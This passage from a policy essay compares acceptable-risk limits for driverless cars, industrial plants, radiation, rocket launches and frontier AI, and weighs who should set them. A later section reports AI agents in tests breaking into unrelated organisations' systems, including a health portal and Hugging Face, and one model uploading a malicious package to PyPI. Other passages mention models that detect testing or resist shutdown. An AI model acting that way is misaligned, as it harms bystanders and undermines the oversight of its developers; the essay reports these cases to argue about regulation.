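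The results may not apply to other roads or companies. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers cities with little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Other companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show whether any company's cars crash less. David Harkey, president of IIHS, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

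### When fewer people die, but different people

A driverless car that is safer overall may still hurt someone whom a human driver would have spared. In late 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat that was sitting under the car while a woman crouched beside it and tried to coax the cat out. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. Driverless cars don't get drunk or tired, but they may make mistakes that people rarely make, and those mistakes could hurt different people.

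Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in a city of a million people, and a company offers to replace all the cars with automated ones that would kill 50. If the danger is spread evenly, each person's annual risk falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Some of the 50 people killed would have survived with human drivers, but the switch had lowered their risk too. The ex ante view would permit the switch, and so would Hansson's criterion if the switch were not unfair in some other way.

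Now suppose the software often fails to recognise wheelchairs. Among the city's 10,000 wheelchair users, annual deaths rise from one to ten, and among everyone else they fall from 99 to 40. The total is still 50, but a wheelchair user's risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, while everyone else's falls to about one in 25,000.

Imposing the risk is still justified under cost-benefit analysis, because 50 fewer people die. It is unfair on the ex ante view, since each wheelchair user's risk has risen by about 15 times as much as anybody else's has fallen. It also fails Hansson's criterion, unless the company offers wheelchair users something that really leaves them better off. The ex post view, which was the strictest about the satellite, could be more permissive here. People on both sides stand to die, and Scanlon allows numbers to decide between equally serious losses, so the 59 people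 saved could outweigh the nine extra deaths.

If people had a right not to have any one party impose a risk on them above one in 100,000 a year, the company would violate it for everyone in the city, even in the version where the danger is spread evenly and everybody is safer. The human drivers it replaced together created twice the risk, but none of them crossed the threshold because each added so little to any one pedestrian's danger. A rule meant to protect bystanders could then keep the more dangerous arrangement because thousands of people share responsibility for it.

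Many people would resist letting the 59 outweigh the nine because they think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Human drivers would kill the 59 if the company kept its cars off the road, but its own product would kill the nine if it released them. On this view, a developer can't subtract the deaths it causes from the deaths it prevents, just as a surgeon can't kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. However, the company's cars would replace an existing danger, whereas the surgeon would create a new one for someone who was otherwise safe. That makes release easier to defend for people whose risk falls, but wheelchair users are closer to the patient's position.

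The distinction between imposing a risk and failing to remove one applies differently to a government. A company that never builds a safer car only fails to remove a risk, but a government that bans the car stops someone who is willing to remove it. A police officer who held back a lifeboat for fear that it would hit other swimmers would need good evidence of that danger, and a government needs similar evidence to ban the car.

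It isn't always clear who caused a death in a crash. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of crashes involving Waymos would include this one, even if the Waymo's software had done nothing wrong.

In the wheelchair example, the company may have options between releasing the cars everywhere and releasing them nowhere. It could make them drive more slowly wherever wheelchair users often cross, or keep them off those streets until it has fixed the software. Either restriction would save fewer lives than an immediate release everywhere. But the company would first need to know that wheelchair users were in danger, and it could not learn that from a figure for all pedestrians, such as Waymo's 93 per cent.

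## How much stricter are official limits for people who did not choose the risk?

The United States has no official limit on how much risk a driverless car company may add to a pedestrian's life. Some older industries do have such limits, which usually allow workers to face more risk than the public. The limit for workers is ten times the limit for the public in British industry, and fifty times in American radiation rules. The gap is larger still in spaceflight, where the US government limits the risk to the public but not to passengers. None of these regulators adopted the factor of 1,000 that Chauncey Starr thought he had found between the voluntary and involuntary risks people accept.

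### Britain's three levels of risk

Until the 1980s, British experts mostly decided among themselves how much danger industry could impose. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had run a public inquiry into a new nuclear power station at Sizewell in Suffolk, wrote that public opinion should underlie such decisions. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines that people could debate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It invited comments, published all of them, and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry examined it.

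HSE set the upper limit for workers at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year because that was the most that large groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE said no large plant should expose a member of the public to a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year. It set a stricter limit for the public because workers know about the risk and have some choice, while the public has no choice and includes especially vulnerable people. HSE decided by judgment rather than calculation that the public's limit should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

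Below these limits, a company must still make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each precaution against how much it would reduce the risk. HSE normally stops asking for improvements once the risk falls to 1 in a million a year, which it calls "broadly acceptable" for both workers and the public. This is roughly a person's chance of being electrocuted at home, and HSE observed that a risk this small doesn't change how people behave.

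Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the second inquiry, wanted the risk to anyone living near a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it.

In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the same approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. It acknowledges that the upper limits rarely force industries to reduce risk, because most already do much better. The average British construction worker had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, so a neighbour exposed to the full limit of 1 in 10,000 would have faced about twice that risk.

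HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, because refusing permission for houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer. It usually advises councils to refuse a significant development if the residents would face more than a 10 in a million chance of dying each year, which is a tenth of the general limit for people who already live there.

HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change these principles. The government has since told the UK Parliament that an independent panel will review how regulators apply them to nuclear power.

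### Radiation limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of scientists, recommends the radiation limits that most countries use. Workers may receive up to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and members of the public may receive up to 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the likely harm to a person's body. The ICRP kept both limits in its 2007 recommendations, after asking for public comments on drafts. Each government decides whether to adopt the limits.

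These limits are close to the British ones. In 1992 HSE estimated that each millisievert added about 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, the annual risk would be 1 in 1,000 for a worker who received 20 millisieverts a year and 1 in 20,000 for a neighbour who received 1 millisievert.

In 1990, the ICRP recommended cutting the workers' limit from 50 millisieverts to 20, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept 50. The Pagosa Daily Post opinion article *Radiation Limits, Off Limits?* (2017) says that NRC staff later proposed adopting 20, but the NRC stopped that work because of the cost. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory now want to relax the public's limit. They argue that studies have generally not found harm from doses below 100 millisieverts received slowly, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling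 Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

| Limits | Workers, per year | Public, per year | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HSE, chance of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| ICRP, millisieverts | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |
| NRC, millisieverts | 50 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Idaho proposal, millisieverts | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its radiation limits but drop the duty to reduce doses below them as far as reasonably achievable. The change could take effect in early 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the duty to telling drivers to obey a 55-mile-an-hour limit and also go as slowly as they reasonably can. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, answered that companies would lose an incentive to protect people.

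Nieh is right that "reasonably" is vague. But according to Reason, which favours looser rules, living within a few miles of a nuclear plant gives people a thousandth of the public dose limit. Plants are unlikely to raise that dose a thousandfold, but the limit alone would allow them to.

### Passengers and people under the flight path

American companies that sell seats on commercial spacecraft must tell passengers in writing about the known risks, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the government has not certified it as safe. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions, then sign a statement that they understand the risk and are flying voluntarily. Congress created this system in 2004 so that the industry could gain experience before the government regulated passenger safety. Congress has repeatedly extended its restrictions on such regulation, most recently until 2028.

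The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, sets numerical limits on the risk to the people below, who sign nothing. Under the federal rule, published in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if the collective risk to the public is no more than 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries), or one for every 10,000 launches. Each member of the public must also face no more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed or seriously injured by the launch.

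A passenger with a 1 in 100 chance of dying on a flight would face 10,000 times the risk that the FAA allows for anyone on the ground. The Space Shuttle's record was slightly worse than 1 in 100, with two fatal losses in 135 flights.

The FAA's figures grew out of practice at military missile ranges, where officials wanted launches to be no more dangerous to people below than ordinary aircraft overhead. Until 2016, the FAA allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. It then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 for all three combined, slightly above the previous total of 90.

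The FAA must publish proposed rules and consider comments from anyone, but people under a flight path may never hear of the proposals. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the comments on five proposals made in October 2026. They came from space organisations, associations and individuals, most of whom supported making licensing less burdensome.

### Twenty-five launches a year

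The FAA's limits apply to each launch separately. In 2025 it gave SpaceX permission to launch Starship up to 25 times a year from Texas. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk of 1 in a million at each of 25 launches would have a 25 in a million chance of death or serious injury over the year. That is 25 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable and two and a half times the level at which it usually advises against new housing, but a quarter of HSE's upper limit.

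The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, because HSE's figures count only deaths, while the FAA's also include casualties who survive. But even if half of the casualties survived, the annual risk of death would be 12.5 in a million.

Each of the 25 launches would comply with the rule, so the FAA would have no reason under it to refuse the last one. Under an annual limit of 1 in a million, the company would have to make each launch safer as it launched more often, and each of the 25 could impose a risk of only 1 in 25 million. The FAA also gives launches to orbit and re-entries separate allowances, so someone who lived under both paths could face twice the risk from every flight.

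The collective limit has the same weakness. The US government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). If every one of them reached the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, the expected total would be 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 casualty a year. Most flights will probably stay well below the limit, but it doesn't cap the total across all flights.

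Annual limits can also hide how risks add up. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a single plant, so a family living between two plants could face twice that. Regulators come closest to tracking a person's total exposure with radiation workers, who wear meters that record their doses, but nobody keeps such a record for people who live under a rocket's path. In the 1990s, British guidance called for an investigation if a radiation worker received 75 millisieverts within five years.

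### The Starship break-ups of 2025

Starship's route from Texas to the open Atlantic crossed busy airspace over the Caribbean. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that the FAA expected "minor or minimal" disruption to flights when it approved the launches in 2022. But on 16 January 2025 a Starship broke up and dropped burning debris across the air routes, and another did the same on 6 March. Some of the January debris landed on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, where it slightly damaged a car but hurt nobody.

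Airline passengers were also exposed. They had accepted the ordinary risks of flying, but they were bystanders to the rocket test. One plane with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel while avoiding the debris, so the pilot declared an emergency and crossed the danger zone to reach an airport. Reports differ on whether one, two or three planes declared fuel emergencies. Dodds's *FAA warns pilots to beware exploding rockets after repeated SpaceX Starship failures* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that SpaceX did not tell the FAA about a break-up until 19 minutes after losing contact with the rocket.

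The FAA's rules required it to keep aircraft out of the area where the chance of being hit by dangerous debris was above 1 in a million. Beyond that area, the FAA relied on emergency no-fly zones that controllers activate after a rocket fails. Pilots there could learn of the danger only after debris started falling.

The FAA did not suspend SpaceX's licence, but for the next launch, in May 2025, it nearly doubled the length of the closed airspace and required SpaceX to avoid busy hours. In January 2026 it issued its first safety alert about the danger that launches pose to aircraft. In the alert, the FAA warned that debris could also fall where it doesn't set up no-fly zones, such as ocean airspace without radar, according to Vogell and Philip in *FAA warns airlines about safety risks from rocket launches, urges 'extreme caution'*.

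Two accidents that injured nobody can't show whether the launches exceeded the FAA's limits, because those limits are on probability. But the accidents do show how much the risk calculation depends on where debris falls. Three of Starship's five launches in 2025 ended in unplanned explosions. For a rocket that fails that often to stay within the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, each failure must cause no more than 0.0001 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.00017, expected casualties. That is about one casualty for every 6,000 failures, which is plausible over empty sea but harder to guarantee over islands and air routes.

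Outsiders can't check the calculation. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes an official report on one of the explosions, which the FAA released with large parts blacked out. The report shows that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the debris, but the FAA refused to reveal where the pieces fell, so the tourists who supplied evidence about a risk to themselves couldn't see the results.

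### The end of the cap on exposed flights

Until 2026 the FAA had one limit that added up exposure over time. Its air traffic controllers normally accept no more than a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophe per flight from any single hazard. FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) let up to 6,412 flights near launches in any 12 months face a risk of up to 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the usual limit. If all of them faced the maximum, there would be 6,412 × 0.0000001 = 0.00064 expected fatal accidents a year, or an average of one every 1,560 years. The chance of no such accident in 80 years, roughly a lifetime, would be about 95 per cent.

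The FAA removed this cap on 8 June 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*), though aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous areas. The number of exposed flights was only about 30 per cent of the cap. But FAA officials had estimated that 640 launches and re-entries a year could reach the cap, and the government wants 1,000 by 2030.

The officials' estimate implies about ten exposed flights for each launch or re-entry. If that ratio stayed the same and every exposed flight faced the maximum risk, 1,000 operations a year would give about an 8 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in 80 years, and 10,000 a year would give about 55 per cent. The FAA could reduce this risk by diverting more flights, but it no longer has a limit on the yearly total that would force it to.

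Other safeguards may go too. In July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 laws for launch licences, including the one that requires environmental reviews, according to Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026). The public can learn from these reviews how launches affect air traffic as well as wildlife. La Nación's *Los cohetes de SpaceX están creando un nuevo dolor de cabeza* (2026) reports that, according to the FAA's environmental assessments, a badly timed Starship launch could affect up to 200 flights an hour. The FAA has also proposed changing its safety analyses and the rules on when a company must abort a flight, and AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* says a broader overhaul will follow in 2027.

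On 13 November 2026, concern about debris from a Starship launch delayed flights between the US West Coast and Hawaii, according to iXBT's *Обломки Starship задержали авиарейсы на западном побережье США* (2026).

### How well founded are the figures?

The ratios between the limits for workers and the public are conventions. Biology can't explain why a worker may receive 20 times the public's dose under the ICRP's limits but 50 times under the NRC's. A worker's consent is a reason to allow her more risk, but it doesn't determine how much more. A convention can still be useful, as a speed limit is, and people have more reason to respect it if they had a chance to influence it. The British limits do fairly well by that standard, since two public inquiries examined the subject and one led to a stricter benchmark.

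The case for a higher limit for workers also depends on their consent. HSE based its limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risks that people in the most dangerous jobs were already taking, but like Starr's accident records, these may include risks that people would have refused if they could. Risktec, a consultancy, calls the figure "quite lenient" for oil and gas plants, which are usually safer than that. If workers have less choice than the limits assume, the remedy is to protect them better, and their lack of choice doesn't justify exposing the public to more risk.

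Limits on risk are harder to apply to new technologies, because a limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers estimate it by breaking an accident into steps. In HSE's simplified example, the pumps that supply a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both happening in a given year is 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million. Engineers have records for the first figure because similar pumps have been running for decades. Even so, HSE admits that the data have many gaps, which engineers fill with their own judgement. In 1988 it allowed for a major release of radiation being up to ten times as likely as calculated.

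A new rocket has a much shorter record, and AI companies that set risk thresholds for their own models may have even less evidence. It would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one launch in 10,000 hurts somebody. Without that record, keeping people out of the way protects them more dependably than a calculated limit. If the closed area is large enough, closing the airspace under a rocket protects a planeload of passengers whether the rocket fails once in a hundred flights or three times in five.

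## Who sets the acceptable risk for frontier AI?

An American rocket company has to show that a launch will cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties. No government has set a comparable limit for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time. The companies that build these systems write their own risk policies, and the laws passed so far mostly require them to publish and follow those policies.

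### Policies the companies write for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks, unless reduced, would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that 27 countries and the European Union made a similar promise there. The governments intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies have done more than the governments to keep their promise. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote later in 2025 that international efforts had still not produced agreement on how much risk from AI is tolerable.

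In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting what their rivals already do better.

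The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance. Several policies describe a harm to avoid, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability for it. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could accept a 1 in 10 chance of such a disaster, or only a 1 in 10 million chance, without contradicting either definition.

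None of the twelve companies documented how it chose its risk tolerance. Nearly all scored zero for seeking guidance from outside sources, such as regulators or the public. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning relevant research and information that companies share in industry forums.

Executives usually make the final decision. Under OpenAI's policy, its leadership makes all final decisions, including "accepting residual risks", though the board can overrule it. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They must share their reports with the board and a separate trust, but the public does not choose any of the executives, board members or trustees involved.

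A low score shows that a company promised little in its policy, but doesn't prove that the company is careless. Companies may do more or less than they write down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had committed in its policy to sharing results. Stelling and colleagues also had to use their own judgement in scoring, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

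A second assessment covered companies' practices as well as their promises. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The institute's expert panel found that the practices of eight companies fell far short of emerging global standards.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

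Several policies let a company take more risk if its rivals do. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said the company might lower its requirements if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it doesn't apply if another company's model could already enable the same one.

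This reasoning works better for some risks than for others. If a terrorist can already get help making a weapon from four chatbots, a fifth that is no more helpful may add very little danger. But suppose five companies each plan to release a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. If four go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 per cent. The fifth release raises it to 9.6 per cent, which is almost as much added risk as if that company had acted alone, so its rivals' recklessness does little to justify the release.

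Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could also lower standards across the industry, because each company's standard becomes part of the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed threshold would put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors carried on regardless. Both concerns are plausible, and a limit that applied to every company would address both.

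Companies can also rewrite their policies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it "would" take various steps, but in the final version that August it mostly said it "may". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and removed specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded on cyber tests when it came out in July. In the third version of its policy, Google DeepMind removed some numerical thresholds and added a clause on competitors.

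In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of its policy, which dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes. An explanation helps outsiders judge a change but gives them no say in it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules too, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

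### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk policy that meets certain criteria, but they define for themselves which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but the Code sets no common limit to judge it against.

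California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their risk policies, which must also cover models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law makes promises more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that says it "may" invite outside testers can hardly violate its policy by not inviting them.

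Illinois also has an audit law. An auditor can check whether a company followed its policy, but can't enforce a limit that the policy doesn't contain. Voluntary audits can also be narrow. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the required executives had signed the required reports without judging whether the risk they accepted was too high.

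On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

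Governments can still step in. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The order restricted who could use the models but did not limit how much risk they could pose to everyone else. In a survey by the institute that closed shortly before the order, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

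### Organisations that did not know they were part of a test

In 2026, several organisations became bystanders to tests involving AI agents like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Some of these agents got into computers that had nothing to do with the tests.

The agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which was one of their targets. Medicare covers nearly everyone who lives permanently in Australia, including people who have never used a chatbot. A patient cannot detect an AI agent in the scheme's computers, so she would depend on the developer to tell the government and on the government to tell her. Until then, she could hardly seek redress.

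More is public about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible during a test.

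Some of Anthropic's victims may have waited longer to find out. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model also uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software library, and it ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems had agreed to use the library, but not to take part in Anthropic's test.

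SB 53 does little for victims like these. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the people exposed, and only California's attorney general can seek its fines. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation may lead to penalties or new safeguards, but it doesn't automatically compensate anyone. An organisation that wanted damages would have to negotiate or sue, as the victims of the Autopilot crash in Florida did.

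### What the public says it would accept

Almost none of the twelve companies earned any credit for asking the public what risk it would accept, but researchers in Australia have asked. They questioned 933 Australians for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), whose technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). One of the researchers, the psychologist Michael Noetel, published the best-known result in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Ninety-four per cent of participants expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but Noetel calculates that it is at least 4,000 times more dangerous.

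Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times greater would mean 600,000 deaths a year. AI is killing far fewer people than that now. The figure is an average over possible futures and depends on forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which Noetel puts at between 2 and 12 per cent.

His article doesn't set out every step, but estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, nearly reproduce his result. The contest defined a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The table assumes a population of 8 billion, spreads the expected deaths over 75 years, and counts a catastrophe short of extinction as 800 million deaths.

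| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The AI experts' estimates give a result close to the 30,000 that Noetel also mentions.

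Almost every step of this comparison can be disputed. The aviation figure is based on recorded deaths, while the AI figure is based on guesses about something that has never happened. Those guesses vary widely depending on who is asked and how catastrophe is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. But they could count $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

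The multiple also depends on choosing aviation as the standard. An expected 590,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,500 per person. That is slightly below the British regulator's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for people living near an industrial plant, but 74 times the level it calls broadly acceptable. The experts' figures give a risk of about 1 in 1,900, well above the British limit. Aviation also had decades of fatal crashes before it became this safe, and few new technologies could have met its present standard at the start.

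It is also unclear what the 94 per cent had in mind. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as an aeroplane may be thinking of a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and may never have considered that AI could end civilisation.

The survey's questions about trade-offs are more informative because they gave people a probability and something to gain or lose. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The questions were hypothetical, the respondents came from one country, and many people find small probabilities hard to judge. Still, the answers suggest that a company that accepted a risk of several per cent would be taking much more risk than many of the people exposed to it would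 choose.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023, while working with OpenAI, the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a measure of risk tolerance called the "Faust parameter", after the scholar in the German legend who sells his soul for knowledge. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defines it as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent.

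Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson's figure is also easy to confuse with his estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone, because both are 2 per cent. He explains in *On being wrong about AI* that he got the estimate by taking the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might, which is about 2.2 per cent. He was joking about the method. A person could sensibly hold one figure without the other, for example by thinking the danger is 2 per cent but refusing to accept more than one in a million.

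Häggström doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own. He thinks some risk must be acceptable, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events ending in global disaster. But he calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At 2 per cent, the expected toll would be 160 million.

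Häggström hesitates to rely on this calculation, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by enormous losses. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it would rule out an act. If he counted the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million risk would come to 10 billion expected deaths. He thinks his argument doesn't need future generations, because he believes AI could kill people alive today and puts the present risk well above 10 per cent. Most of the superforecasters would disagree with that estimate.

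A Faust parameter is also a personal preference. Aaronson might accept his 2 per cent risk for himself, but he couldn't take it without exposing everyone else to it. If half of Australians would refuse a 1 per cent risk in return for a cooler planet and 20 more years of life, they would presumably refuse a 2 per cent risk in return for a theory of quantum gravity.

Häggström's most useful warning is that a company could take the 2 per cent risk repeatedly. If OpenAI accepted that risk for one model, it would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. The risks would add up, as they do under the FAA's limit for each rocket launch. If each of 35 releases had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51 per cent. To keep the total risk across all 35 at 2 per cent, each release could have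 a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

Real releases are not independent. If the danger depended mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces trustworthy models, the 35 releases might be nearly all safe or nearly all dangerous, and the total risk could stay close to 2 per cent. But later models are usually more capable, so the risk of each release might rise. A risk limit for each model therefore can't reliably protect people unless someone also tracks the total, and a single company can't control how many models its rivals release.

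### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have some good reasons to want control over these decisions. They have the best access to the models and the most experience testing them, whereas governments often lack people who could check their work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security experts, some respondents complained that American officials had "no independent capacity for evaluation". A regulator that didn't understand the models might forbid something harmless or approve something dangerous.

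But the same respondents worried that this dependence lets companies shape policy for profit. Their complaint is a reason to give governments more expertise, but it doesn't show that developers should choose the limit. Developers could report what they know about a model's dangers and let someone else decide whether to accept them, much as a nuclear company calculates its plant's risk and a regulator sets the standard. Most of the experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level they would tolerate.

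Developers also argue that they learn things from gradual release that they cannot learn from tests. OpenAI made this point after it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Häggström agrees that testing has limits, since no finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The staff who test a model are exposed to it before anyone knows whether it is safe.

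Learning from release works only if the mistakes are small enough to correct. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days. It couldn't undo a pandemic that a model had helped someone start, or roll back a model that resisted being switched off. Häggström concludes that before release, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small, and he thinks present tests can't show this. Taken strictly, his standard could stop releases indefinitely, because nobody knows how to meet it. He would accept that, and wants regulation in the United States followed by international agreements.

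Aaronson would put the burden of proof on those who want to stop AI. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars either. He asks what right anyone would have to take the models away now. He cites nuclear power as an example of misplaced caution, arguing that its opponents were certain they were protecting the world but left it more dependent on fossil fuels.

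Aaronson's history is a fair warning that stopping a technology can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that its developers should choose the risk. Cars became much safer after governments began to regulate them. Aaronson also pointed out in February 2023 that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT hadn't killed anyone. That was a reasonable argument against banning the chatbots of the time, but it hardly applies to models that can break into other organisations' computers.

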